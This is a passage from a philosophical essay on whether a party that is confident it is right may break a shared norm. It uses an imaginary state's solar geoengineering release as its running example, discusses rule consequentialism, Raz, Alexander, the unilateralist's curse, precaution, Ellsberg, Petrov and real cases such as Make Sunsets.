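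Someone who includes these biases in the calculation and then does whatever comes out best may still go wrong because, as Yudkowsky points out, the second calculation can be corrupted too. The table of false alarms gives an example. Suppose 1 in 5 cases are exceptions, and a government raises false alarms 20 per cent of the time but believes it does so 0.1 per cent of the time. Even after carefully allowing for its own fallibility, it will be 99.6 per cent sure that it should break the rule, when it ought to be 54 per cent sure. The evidence on calibration suggests that this kind of mistake is common.

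Yudkowsky also observes that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always want looser rules, though a better understanding of the dangers should sometimes lead to stricter ones. He warns against waiting until one is tempted before deciding whether one's judgment is better than the rule. This is sound advice, but it doesn't show that every injunction is good, because the people who adopt a rule are fallible too. If they choose badly, anyone who follows the rule automatically will repeat their mistake.

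Yudkowsky himself won't say that such rules have no exceptions. One of his sample injunctions is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you. He describes how Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs boarded a Norwegian ferry during the Second World War to destroy a shipment of heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. When a watchman discovered them, they told him they were escaping the Gestapo, and he let them stay. Haukelid considered warning him but thought it might endanger the mission. The ferry sank and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, yet he can't bring himself to condemn what Haukelid did.

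### Why a rule might bind someone who is right

Moore and Yudkowsky both tell people to keep rules because they are likely to be wrong about the exceptions. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked why anyone should keep a rule when she *knows* that breaking it would do more good. In *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973) he accuses people who would keep it of "rule worship". They presumably value the rule because it makes people happier, so following it when it doesn't seems irrational. Smart thinks it is irrelevant that keeping the rule is best in most cases. He also thinks it doesn't matter that everyone keeping the rule would be better than everyone breaking it, because some people can keep it while others break it.

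Moore could answer that nobody ever has such knowledge about her own case. R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, developed this kind of answer into a theory with two levels of moral thinking. People with enough time and information work out which rules have the best results, which is the critical level, and in everyday life they follow those rules without calculating, which is the intuitive level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* groups Hare with Moore. Both think that an act's results make it right or wrong, but that people should usually decide what to do by following familiar rules.

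On this theory, the twentieth state might do the wrong thing by keeping the moratorium and yet decide in the right way. Such splits are familiar from medicine, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics find them paradoxical. A doctor who follows a good guideline and harms an unusual patient has decided well, even if another treatment would have been better. A bigger difficulty is knowing when to think at the critical level. The twentieth state has spent years on its analysis and isn't in a hurry, so it can claim to be doing so already. If that claim is true, Hare's theory gives the state little reason to keep the moratorium beyond the damage a breach would do and the chance that its analysis is still mistaken.

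*Rule consequentialism* goes further, because it makes the rules themselves determine what is right. According to Brad Hooker's *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, an act is wrong if it breaks the best code of rules. The best code is the one that would have the highest expected value, with some priority for the worst off, if nearly everyone in each new generation came to accept it. Someone who steals because she expects it to do slightly more good than harm acts wrongly, even if she is right.

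Critics have argued that the best code of rules would contain an exception for every case in which breaking a rule does more good, so in practice it would permit the same acts as having no rules. Rule consequentialists reply that people have to learn the code and trust one another to keep it. If a rule has many exceptions, people can too easily persuade themselves that one applies, and others will stop trusting them to follow the rule. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a complicated code would do 5 units more good than a simple one once people had accepted it. But teaching the complicated code would take away 7 units of good and teaching the simple one would take away 1, so the simple code is better overall.

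Hooker thinks it is consistent to keep such a rule even when breaking it would do more good. He starts his case for rule consequentialism from moral convictions that most people already have, such as that stealing is wrong, and looks for an impartial principle that justifies them. His position is coherent because this case doesn't start from a duty to produce as much good as possible, but it won't satisfy someone like Smart, who values rules only for their results.

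The best code would still contain an exception for preventing disasters. Hooker thinks it should let someone take another person's car if that is the only way to reach a nuclear power station in time to prevent a disaster. The exception doesn't allow people to break rules for small gains. It may be unclear what counts as a disaster. *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, a University of Southampton paper, examines this problem in detail. But 100,000 deaths from heat surely count, so Hooker's exception seems to permit a release.

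An exception for preventing disasters works in a rule against taking other people's cars because people rarely take a car for that reason. But nearly every government that wanted to cool the planet would be trying to prevent a disaster, so if each could apply the exception for itself, the moratorium would forbid almost nothing. Hooker is concerned about exceptions that people too readily apply to themselves, and that concern counts against including this one, at least in so simple a form.

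The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a different explanation of how rules bind. People weigh ordinary reasons against each other, but a rule gives them an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. If two companies asked an arbitrator to settle a dispute, and each followed her decision only when it agreed with her, they might as well not have asked. Her decision is meant to replace the arguments she has already considered. Similarly, if the twenty states weighed the benefits of cooling when they agreed on the moratorium, the twentieth may not use those benefits to justify breaking it. It could still appeal to something the negotiators had not considered.

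Raz thought that people should accept an authority in this way when they will do better by following it than by using their own judgment, so the authority's reliability is crucial. He also distinguished large mistakes from clear ones. A long sum can be off by thousands, and no one can tell without adding it up again. But if all the numbers are whole and the total is a fraction, the mistake is clear at a glance, however small. The twentieth state's complaint about the moratorium depends on a long and disputed calculation, so it can't be checked without redoing that calculation.

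Some philosophers suspect that exclusionary reasons are an empty or inconsistent idea. In *The most compelling instances of exclusionary reasons are those which Joseph Raz, in essence, overlooked*, Andrea Faggion defends the idea by pointing to a category of reasons that matters especially in affectionate relationships. That defense may succeed, but it helps little with agreements between governments.

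### The gap between making a rule and following it

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander doubts that any theory can fully reconcile the reasons of those who make a rule with the reasons of those who have to follow it. In *The Gap* (1991), he argues that lawmakers may have good reason to adopt a rule without exceptions, because people would apply the exceptions wrongly too often. But someone facing a case that really should be an exception may have good reason to break the rule, even after counting the damage her breach will do to it, and neither she nor the lawmakers have made a mistake.

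The states can't close this gap by agreeing to "keep the moratorium unless there is better reason to break it". That rule would be almost useless, since each government would act on its own judgment, as it would have done anyway. Alexander also considers a proposal by Frederick Schauer that would narrow the gap but not close it. Under this proposal, people may break a rule only if the reasons for breaking it are stronger by some fixed amount. Suppose the moratorium allowed a release only if it would save at least 200,000 lives on balance. The twentieth state expects to save 92,000, so it would have to hold back. Yet if its estimate is correct and already includes the damage to the moratorium, it still has a reason to save those 92,000 people.

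Alexander argues that even if people are too fallible to judge particular cases, they may be better at choosing rules, because rule-makers may have more expertise or decide under better conditions. For example, governments negotiating a moratorium before anyone has a release ready have less to gain from a particular answer.

Keeping rules out of habit may avoid the gap, but only for those who haven't reconsidered them. Sherwin (2016), in *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, considers the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of plans, on which it can be rational to act on an earlier intention without reconsidering it. A government that has decided to keep the moratorium needn't reopen the question every time somebody proposes a release. But Bratman also thinks that acting on the old intention is no longer rational once someone has reconsidered and concluded that she should do otherwise, as the twentieth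 state did long ago.

Sherwin objects that keeping rules in this way requires people to ignore evidence. She cites a story by the nineteenth-century writer W. K. Clifford about a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship's safety and sends its passengers to their deaths. Philosophers disagree about whether people have a duty to form a belief whenever they have relevant evidence. Even so, a government would be hard to defend if it refused to look at evidence that its inaction was killing people.

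The gap is narrower than the state may think, though. Even if its scientists have good evidence for a release, the state might be only 83 per cent likely to be right that this case is an exception. If it needs to be 88 per cent sure, it has no reason "all things considered" to break the moratorium, because its own unreliability is one of the things to consider. A state is in Alexander's gap only if it still favours a release after allowing for its unreliability and for the example it would set.

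People judging the state face the same gap. It may be right for the others to punish a breach that was itself right, because a policy of excusing such breaches would encourage mistaken ones. Alexander admits that people find it hard to punish someone they think did the right thing. He mentions making the punishment more automatic as one remedy. Before they know who might carry out a release, the nineteen states could agree on trade penalties for any release.

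### What the state owes to others

A state that is right about the release may still owe it to the others to keep the moratorium. Lovett (2025), in *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity*, begins with the example that pushing ahead to board a bus is wrong in London, where people queue, but not in Rome, where whoever is quickest gets on. Lovett argues that people have weighty obligations they can meet only together, such as sharing goods fairly. The most reliable way to meet them is to maintain good social norms, so each person has a duty to do a fair share towards upholding those norms.

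This reason to keep a norm doesn't weaken as the state's climate forecast improves. If the states have a joint obligation to protect humanity from reckless experiments with the atmosphere, and the moratorium is how they meet it, a twentieth state that broke the moratorium would be leaving its share to the other nineteen. But the states presumably also have a joint obligation to protect people from deadly heat. If nobody is doing anything about the heat, the twentieth state can argue that keeping the moratorium is not enough to do its share.

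A bad agreement can also be better than continuing to disagree. In *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One* (2026), Alexander looks back on his work with Schauer. They argued that officials should generally follow the US Supreme Court's interpretation of the Constitution even when they think it mistaken, because a settled answer lets people coordinate. They allowed that a settlement could be so bad that having none would be better.

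Alexander and Schauer's hardest case was *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision in which the US Supreme Court ruled that the constitution excluded Black people from citizenship and protected slavery. Abraham Lincoln refused to accept its reasoning as binding. Alexander and Schauer saw no inconsistency in saying that the court was right, from its perspective, to demand obedience and that Lincoln was morally right to disobey. In the same way, the nineteen states might be right to insist on the moratorium and the twentieth right to break it. A successful release would therefore not prove that the nineteen should have made an exception.

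Many of those who suffer from the moratorium had no part in making it. A symposium in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2025) discusses a similar problem in war. Renzo (2025) defends the view that soldiers can have a duty to obey when a legitimate government orders them, in good faith, to fight a war that is in fact unjust, even though the victims are not subject to that government's authority. In *The Weight of Authority in War*, David Estlund acknowledges that this view conflicts with deep intuitions about how grave killing is, but argues that the more restrictive view conflicts with deep intuitions too.

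If authority can sometimes oblige a soldier to kill people who ought not to be killed, it can presumably oblige a state to keep its aircraft on the ground while people it could have saved die. Even if soldiers should disobey such orders, the state might still have to keep the moratorium, because letting people die seems easier to justify than killing them. The comparison also depends on the moratorium having authority like a legitimate government's, and the twentieth state could say that it only made an agreement with nineteen equals.

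### Whether a norm on new technology has a track record

Moore's argument works best for rules that people have kept, and sometimes broken, for centuries. He thought hardly any others qualified, and that the arguments for and against a rule were usually equally good unless people both widely practised and strongly enforced it. In cases of doubt, he advised people to consider directly how good or bad the effects of their action would be. A moratorium on something no government has ever done looks like a case of doubt.

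We would need about 3,000 independent cases, with no justified breach among them, to be 95 per cent confident that justified breaches are rarer than 1 in 1,000. We would need 14 such cases to rule out a rate as high as 1 in 5. The moratorium has none, and keeping it for fifty years wouldn't supply any, because nobody would learn what a release would have done. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA is slightly more informative, though it is only one case. The dangers turned out to be minimal, so a scientist who ignored the pause might have done no direct harm, but she would still have damaged a useful agreement.

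The states could instead treat the moratorium as an example of the much older rule that people should keep their agreements. That rule has the long record that Moore's argument needs. But most agreements concern much smaller matters, so their record may be a poor guide to how often it is right to break one when many thousands of lives are at stake, just as Australia's earlier rabbit releases were a poor guide to Thomas Austin's. The choice of comparison matters because the same judge, after deciding that a case is an exception, is right 2 per cent of the time if exceptions are 1 in 1,000 and 83 per cent of the time if they are 1 in 5.

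A new norm can have other support. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to restrain lone action, and its force depends on how many parties can act and how often they make mistakes, not on the history of a particular technology. The negotiators may also have been more impartial than a government that has already paid for the aircraft, although they probably knew less about cooling the planet than its scientists do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that social changes regularly have unexpected effects, which usually seem to be bad, so when two moral codes seem equally good, people should prefer the one closer to existing morality. The moratorium is new, but it continues existing practice, because no government has ever altered the sky on purpose.

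The twentieth state can therefore follow Moore's advice to weigh the effects directly, as long as it accounts for the chance that it is mistaken. Suppose it doesn't know whether 1 in 1,000 breaches is justified or 1 in 5, and thinks each equally likely. With a 5 per cent false alarm rate, it should be about 68 per cent sure that this is a real exception, well short of the 88 per cent it needs. To reach 88 per cent, it would need grounds to believe that almost 3 in 10 breaches of such a moratorium are justified. If it has those grounds, it should share them with the other states, because a moratorium that is wrong that often needs rewriting, and the twentieth state can propose changes without breaking the moratorium.

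## When breaking the norm can be justified

History seems to offer plenty of justified breaches of good rules, though Moore thought nobody could ever tell which breaches were justified. Ignaz Semmelweis told fellow doctors to wash their hands before delivering babies, and many resented it. Harriet Tubman broke the law to lead people out of slavery, and Oskar Schindler bribed Nazi officials to save his Jewish workers. Critics of the principle of conformity conclude from such cases that lone action does far more good than harm in most areas. They add that people hardly need another reason to conform, since employers, friends and courts already punish dissent.

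Bostrom and colleagues accept that the world might not have been better off if everyone had followed their principle in the past, and an earlier draft admitted that, under the principle, Galileo perhaps should have obeyed the Catholic Church. But they think the record of lone action may look better than it is, because people remember successes more than failures. Suppose 100 people defy their peers and 20 turn out to be right. If historians write about 90 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures, readers will learn of 18 successes and 8 failures, and will think that lone action succeeds 69 per cent of the time.

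People may overestimate how often lone action succeeds, but it could still do good overall. If 20 of 100 lone acts succeed, and each success gains ten units while each failure loses one, the acts gain 120 units in total. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the successes may have been rarer but more extreme. When a choice affects all of civilisation, though, the worst failure could outweigh all past successes combined. The historical record can't include a failure that bad, because nobody would be left to record it.

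Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that past societies may have been too conformist for other reasons. If scholars deferred too much to the Church, the unilateralist's curse would have helped by making them more defiant, but it could still do harm in a group without that deference. They suspect that modern science is such a group, since researchers now win prizes for originality. The critics reply that the old pressures to conform persist. Both could be right about different people, since a junior doctor who contradicts a surgeon may lose her job, while a powerful government has no employer to punish it for dissent.

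Famous examples show that breaking a norm can be justified, but not how often it is. Finding that out would require a list of people who had the chance to defy a norm, including those who failed and those who held back, drawn up by someone who didn't know how things turned out. Historians would then estimate what would have happened if each person had chosen differently, since someone else might have made the same discovery a year later, and weigh the results by their size. They would also have to compare similar cases. Semmelweis is a poor guide to altering the atmosphere, because a hospital could try handwashing for a month and then stop.

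### Ellsberg and Petrov

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the American think tank RAND, had worked on a secret history of the Vietnam War for the Department of Defense. The 7,000-page history, later known as the Pentagon Papers, showed that one president after another had lied to the public about the war. According to UMass Amherst's *Wouldn’t you go to prison to help end this war?*, Ellsberg began copying it in October 1969 and first took it to senators who opposed the war, but they turned him down. The *New York Times* began publishing it on 13 June 1971.

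Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when its computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) describes this as a breach of his instructions to rely on the computer. He was suspicious partly because the alert had passed nearly thirty checks so easily, but he put the odds of a false alarm at only 50-50. The alert was false, triggered when a satellite registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches.

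Ellsberg could not undo a disclosure. He told Neil Sheehan, a *Times* reporter, that once Sheehan had a copy of the study, Ellsberg would no longer control it, and at first he allowed him only to take notes. But *Pentagon Papers*, an extract from Ellsberg's memoirs, recounts how Sheehan secretly copied the whole study while Ellsberg was away. The *Times* had been working on it for more than a month when Ellsberg agreed to hand it over. Anyone who plans to release dangerous information in stages should expect to lose control of it at the first stage. Ellsberg reduced the possible damage by keeping back four volumes about peace negotiations, which he agreed were especially sensitive.

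Petrov was probably too pessimistic in believing that nobody could correct his mistake if he made one. If missiles had been on their way, Soviet ground radar would have picked them up before they landed. Reporting a false alarm as a real attack would have been the more dangerous mistake, because nobody can recall a nuclear missile. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) quotes a retired Russian general, Vladimir Dvorkin, who thinks the Soviet leaders would have waited for the radar in any case. At least three levels of command also stood between Petrov and a decision to launch. So he may not have saved the world, but he couldn't be sure of that at the time.

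Stanislav Petrov made the better choice in not passing on the missile warning, even if the odds that it was real were 50-50. A faster warning might have helped the Soviet Union retaliate against a real attack, but it would have saved few of the people in the missiles' path. If there was no attack, the warning might have started a war. Deterrence depends on officers passing warnings on, which is a good reason for having the rule, but that reason had less force here because Soviet forces were designed to survive a first strike and retaliate afterwards.

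Both men put other people at risk. Ellsberg himself faced up to 115 years in prison until a judge dismissed the case in 1973 for government misconduct. His willingness to go to prison is good evidence that he was sincere, but it didn't protect the soldiers and diplomats whom the disclosure might have harmed. Petrov had no time to ask anyone, and whichever report he made exposed millions of people to a risk they knew nothing about.

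The two acts also left other people with choices. Ellsberg gave Congress and the voters information they could use to decide what to do about the war. He did take away the government's option of keeping the secret, and when courts stopped two newspapers from publishing, other newspapers with copies kept publishing. Petrov's report left the Soviet leaders free to wait for the radar. But if the twentieth state releases its particles, the other nineteen can only live with the result or try to stop that state, perhaps by force.

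UMass Amherst also traces President Nixon's resignation, and indirectly the end of the war, to the crimes his staff committed while pursuing Ellsberg. Even if that is right, Ellsberg couldn't have foreseen those effects, so they do little to justify his decision.

### A norm that protects its makers

Ellsberg's best defence is that the secrecy rules protected officials instead of the public. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon Papers* gives evidence for this from the government's own lawyer, Erwin Griswold. He told the Supreme Court in 1971 that eleven items in the papers would cause "great and irreparable harm" to national security. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of such a threat, and that officials who classify documents worry mainly about embarrassment.

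When the people who keep a norm also benefit from it, their restraint is weak evidence that breaking it would do harm. Most people who could have leaked the papers presumably thought doing so was wrong, but many had also helped run the war. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an imaginary vote on the leak could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported it. This is reasonable as long as the would-be leaker doesn't choose voters for their likely answer. Citizens who were paying for the war and being sent to fight it deserved a say, whatever they thought of the leak.

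Showing that a norm is corrupt removes a reason to obey it but doesn't make the act it forbids safe. The staff of the *Progressive* may have been right about nuclear secrecy, but publishing the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb was still dangerous. Someone who breaks a corrupt norm should therefore break it only where it is corrupt. Ellsberg came close to this when he leaked the history in the Pentagon Papers but withheld the volumes on diplomatic negotiations.

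Ellsberg had also tried people with authority over the officials concerned. Besides the senators, he approached Congressman Pete McCloskey, who had his committee's chairman officially request the study. The Secretary of Defense had already refused it to a Senate committee several times. Ellsberg therefore had evidence that official requests would fail, which someone who merely expects a refusal lacks.

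The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the newspapers could publish. Two of the six, Potter Stewart and Byron White, expected publication to do real harm, but thought the government had not met the very high standard for stopping it in advance. White added that prosecutors might still charge the newspapers afterwards. A society can thus decline to prevent a breach in advance and remain free to punish it later.

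The twentieth state could complain that the states that wrote the moratorium left out the hot countries that need cooling most. That is a good reason to reopen the talks and include those countries, but it doesn't entitle the state to act in their name. If they asked for a release, the state's case would be much stronger, though people elsewhere would still bear the risk.

### When waiting is dangerous

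A government may argue that people will die while it waits for agreement. Its opponents often answer with the *precautionary principle*, roughly "better safe than sorry". Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version came from a meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

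Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but objects that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. Keeping a new drug off the market until it has passed long trials protects people from side effects, but others die for lack of the drug. Banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Spending money on safety also carries a risk, because it can leave people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. By one disputed estimate, a rule that costs 200 million dollars a year leads to as many as 30 deaths. A proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost about that much and might have saved anywhere from six to more than a hundred lives a year.

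Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They fear losses more than they value gains, and they tend to think nature is kind. Opponents of a release may also find it easier to picture a ruined sky than a hundred thousand separate deaths from heat.

The objection applies both to the twentieth state's critics, if they say only that a release is risky, and to the state, if it says only that delay is risky. The Wingspread statement is also less one-sided than its best-known sentences suggest. The full text, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reprints, requires an open and democratic process that includes the people who may be affected, and an examination of all the alternatives, "including no action". A state that went ahead alone would fail the first requirement even if it had carefully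 met the second.

Philosophers have tried to turn the slogan into an exact rule. *Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Minimax regret* means working out how far each option could fall short of the best one available in each set of circumstances, then choosing the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The encyclopedia illustrates both with Hansson's example of a dying lake, where adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm the animals that drink there.

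| | Iron would save the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst result of adding iron is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. But doing nothing could turn out as much as 7 units worse than adding iron, while adding iron could turn out at most 5 units worse than doing nothing, so minimax regret favours adding it. Both rules have defenders who consider them the right form of precaution, so "better safe than sorry" isn't enough to decide whether to act.

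Maximin also gives absurd advice in ordinary cases. It favours an option worth 7 or 6 over one worth 15 or 5, even if the second is 99 per cent likely to yield 15. Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that people should use it only under four conditions:

- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
- the people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
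- the other options could have unacceptable results;
- the feared outcomes are realistic.

This narrower rule avoids Sunstein's objection because it applies to far fewer cases. It may not apply to the release. The probabilities are certainly unreliable and human extinction is unacceptable, but few people would consider saving 100,000 lives a minor gain. Some defenders of the rule reply that certain outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh, but that would bring back the problem with Jonas's rule, which forbade a release however small the risk. And if unchecked warming could also end in an unacceptable disaster, the rule is of little help, because both options have intolerable worst cases.

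The condition that outcomes be realistic is also hard to apply. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that others have called it an "anti-paranoia requirement", because without it people would have to guard against every imaginable disaster. Some philosophers doubt that any single rule will do. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation fit our intuitions better than Gardiner's rule. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends earlier proofs against precautionary rules to cases where probabilities are unknown or values can't be compared, the cases in which defenders had hoped the rules would be safe.

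The twentieth state can do without such a rule if it asks how long it needs to wait and how many lives would be lost in that time. Suppose the 100,000 lives would be saved evenly over ten years, so a year's delay would lose 10,000. If the state's safety argument has the kind of flaw discussed earlier, a release would bring an expected net loss of 708,000 lives. A year of outside scrutiny is then worthwhile if it has more than about a 1.4 per cent chance of revealing such a flaw and stopping the release. Even if never acting would be terrible, the state can justify going ahead now only by showing that it would almost certainly learn nothing from further talks, or that the heat is about to become far more deadly.

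### A small step that others can undo

Bostrom and colleagues think the unilateralist's curse is milder when others can reverse a mistake. It doesn't vanish, because reversing the mistake takes resources and the harm may come before anyone notices. Parties that disagree may also keep undoing each other's work.

A small step can be hard to reverse. Thomas Austin released only a few rabbits in Australia, but they multiplied and spread. Asking whether a step's effects would fade or spread if left alone is therefore more useful than asking how small it is at first. By this test, publishing a dangerous recipe is a large step even if few people read it at first.

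Suppose the twentieth state proposes a trial in which a single aircraft releases particles that will fall out of the air within two years. The cooling would be slight and temporary, but the other states would remember that it had broken the moratorium. Each of them might then feel entitled to a small trial of its own, and nobody would have assessed the combined effect of twenty trials. The state could instead ask the others to amend the moratorium to permit trials of this size. They have little reason to refuse if the trial is harmless. If they still refuse, they may be worried about what would come after it, and the state should find out whether that worry is justified.

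### Someone else will do it anyway

According to the *replaceability argument*, one may go ahead because someone else would otherwise do the same thing or worse. Joseph Rotblat reasoned roughly this way about a German bomb when he broke his silence in 1939. AI companies also use the argument, as the next section discusses.

The case for breaking the norm depends first on a prediction about other people, which may be wrong. Rotblat later decided that he had misjudged the Germans and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. If nineteen governments had just voted against a release, the twentieth would have even less excuse for such a mistake.

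A party that is fairly confident someone else would act anyway is still to blame for part of the harm. Suppose a state is considering a release that would bring a net loss of 708,000 lives, and there is a 90 per cent chance that another state would carry out an identical one. By going ahead, the first state still adds a tenth of that loss in expectation, or about 71,000 lives. If the other state would have waited five years, going first also removes five years in which someone might have found the flaw.

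Acting on this argument can also make its prediction come true. Suppose each of the twenty states would prefer that nobody released anything, but thinks each of the others has a 5 per cent chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one of the other nineteen does so is then 62 per cent. Each state could conclude that a release is likely anyway and that it may as well be the one to do it properly. All twenty would then prepare for a release that none of them wanted. A government that announces that "somebody is bound to do it" makes this more likely, because the others will raise their estimates. If the states instead promised one another not to release anything, and allowed inspections, the prediction might become false.

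Even if the prediction is right and nothing the state does will change the outcome, the state may still be responsible. If two states each released enough particles to cause a disaster, each could truthfully say that the disaster would have happened even if it had released none. If that excused them, neither would be responsible for a disaster that both had deliberately risked. Similarly, a thief who takes an unattended wallet can't keep it on the grounds that the next passer-by would have stolen it.

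The argument that someone else would otherwise do something *worse* is harder to dismiss. In his half of *Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams imagines George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. George can take a job developing them, and if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will get it. Someone who judges actions only by their results should probably tell him to accept. Williams objects that this ignores how closely George's actions are tied to his deepest commitments, and that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do.

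Even for those who judge by results, the example works only because there is a single job, so George keeps the other chemist out by taking it. A careful release by the twentieth state might not keep a reckless state out, and could encourage it by showing that releases are possible and that the moratorium is weak. The twentieth state would need evidence that releasing first would stop the reckless one, and that warning the remaining eighteen would not.

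### Questions for a would-be exception

A party that wants to break a shared norm should be able to answer the following questions, preferably in writing and to someone who is free to disagree.

1. Have people with no stake in the result tried to find mistakes in the safety argument? The risk from a flawed argument may be far larger than the risk the argument estimates.
2. Would the step still seem good if everyone else who could take it had a less favourable estimate? The unilateralist's curse makes this likely for whoever goes ahead.
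3. How bad would the step be if the party's values were mistaken? Moral uncertainty matters most when the possible wrong is much larger than the benefit.
4. How often have people in the party's position been right when they felt sure of an exception? Moore's argument depends on this, and so does the calculation of false alarms.
5. Who bears the risk, and have they or their representatives had a say? This question comes from the ethics of imposing risk and would remain even if the party's estimate were perfect.
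6. Who has the authority to change the norm, and what happened when the party asked them? If the norm is corrupt, the party should be able to name the people it protects and show that the proper route is closed, as Ellsberg could.
7. What would be lost by waiting just long enough to check and to ask? Sunstein's objection means that the party has to count the harm of delay, and its critics do too.
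8. Could others stop the step or undo it without the party's help? The curse is milder if they can, and Petrov's report is easier to defend because it left his superiors free to wait for the radar.
9. If someone else would act anyway, what is the evidence, and would going first prevent it? Otherwise every party can use the same excuse.

Petrov had no time for a list like this, and he couldn't have given good answers to the fifth and sixth questions. His answers to the seventh and eighth were strong enough that he didn't need them, because he had only minutes to decide and he chose the report that others could still correct. The twentieth state has had years to decide, and it has an outside check on its science. It has also put its case to the other governments, but those governments rejected it, most of the people at risk have had no say, and nobody could undo the disaster if its scientists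 were wrong.

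## Four cases judged by these steps

The twentieth state is imaginary, but several real parties have been in a similar position. Companies have put small amounts of material into the ocean and the atmosphere, astronomers and artists have sent messages to other stars, and AI developers are building systems that some of them say could end humanity. Some biologists who once hoped to make "mirror" bacteria have instead asked their whole field to hold back.

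### Iron in the sea, sulphur in the sky

In July 2012 a company owned by the village of Old Massett, on the islands of Haida Gwaii off western Canada, poured more than 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific. Iron feeds plankton, which take up carbon dioxide and feed fish, and the company hoped to revive the salmon and sell carbon credits. The members of the London Convention, a treaty on dumping at sea, had already agreed in 2008 that nobody should fertilise the ocean except for legitimate scientific research. The company said that it was doing research and that Canadian officials had known its plans. The treaty's members expressed grave concern, and Canadian investigators searched the company's offices. Its defenders later pointed to large salmon catches in 2013, but catches vary so much from year to year that one good season is weak evidence that the iron worked.

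The public had less say in Make Sunsets' balloon launches than the villagers, who had voted to pay for the iron. Luke Iseman and Andrew Song founded the American company in 2022. It sells "cooling credits" and launches balloons of sulphur dioxide, a gas that forms reflective particles in the stratosphere. In *Actively Launching*, Iseman (2022) told an online geoengineering group about the first two launches after they had happened. He offered to carry other people's instruments and to help others set up their own launches, which would increase the number of parties able to act alone. The climate scientist Daniele Visioni (2022) replied that the company's lack of clarity went against researchers' calls for openness and inclusive decisions.

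So far the physical effect is negligible. The company had reported releasing about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide by May 2025, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) web page *Government Action*. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released about 20 million tons and cooled the planet by about 0.3 degrees for a couple of years, according to the EPA's *Frequent Questions*. If cooling were proportional to the amount released, 0.1 tons would lower the temperature by less than two billionths of a degree.

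The precedent could matter much more, though others have not imitated Make Sunsets quite as Moore feared. After the company released balloons in Mexico, the Mexican government announced that it would ban such experiments, but it had not finalised any rules by July 2025. Tennessee and Florida have passed bans. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* reports that researchers largely oppose the launches because they think these discredit more responsible work. The company's example may therefore hurt careful scientists. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* adds that publicly visible experiments have met strong opposition while similar ones advance out of sight, which rewards secrecy.

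Whether Make Sunsets broke a shared norm is less clear than in the Canadian case. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a moratorium on geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, but it is not legally binding and allows small scientific studies, and the United States never joined the convention. No American federal law deals specifically with solar geoengineering. The EPA demanded information from the company in April 2025 and began reviewing whether the agency could stop the launches. Its head, Lee Zeldin, called the idea terrible but said a larger release would more clearly violate the Clean Air Act, according to The Lion's *‘Terrible idea’*. In December 2026 the company was still selling credits and reported having $527,318, enough for about 13 months. Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026), which repeats these unaudited figures, found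 no federal order to shut the company down.

Stardust, an American-Israeli company, has much more money and has been more cautious about releasing anything. It has raised $75 million to develop particles, a way of dispersing them, and equipment to monitor them. Its researchers Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026) admit in *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* that some risks are inevitable, and that no experiment small enough to be harmless can show what a full release would do to the climate. That part of the safety case has to rest on models, so the flawed-argument risk will remain however well the small tests go.

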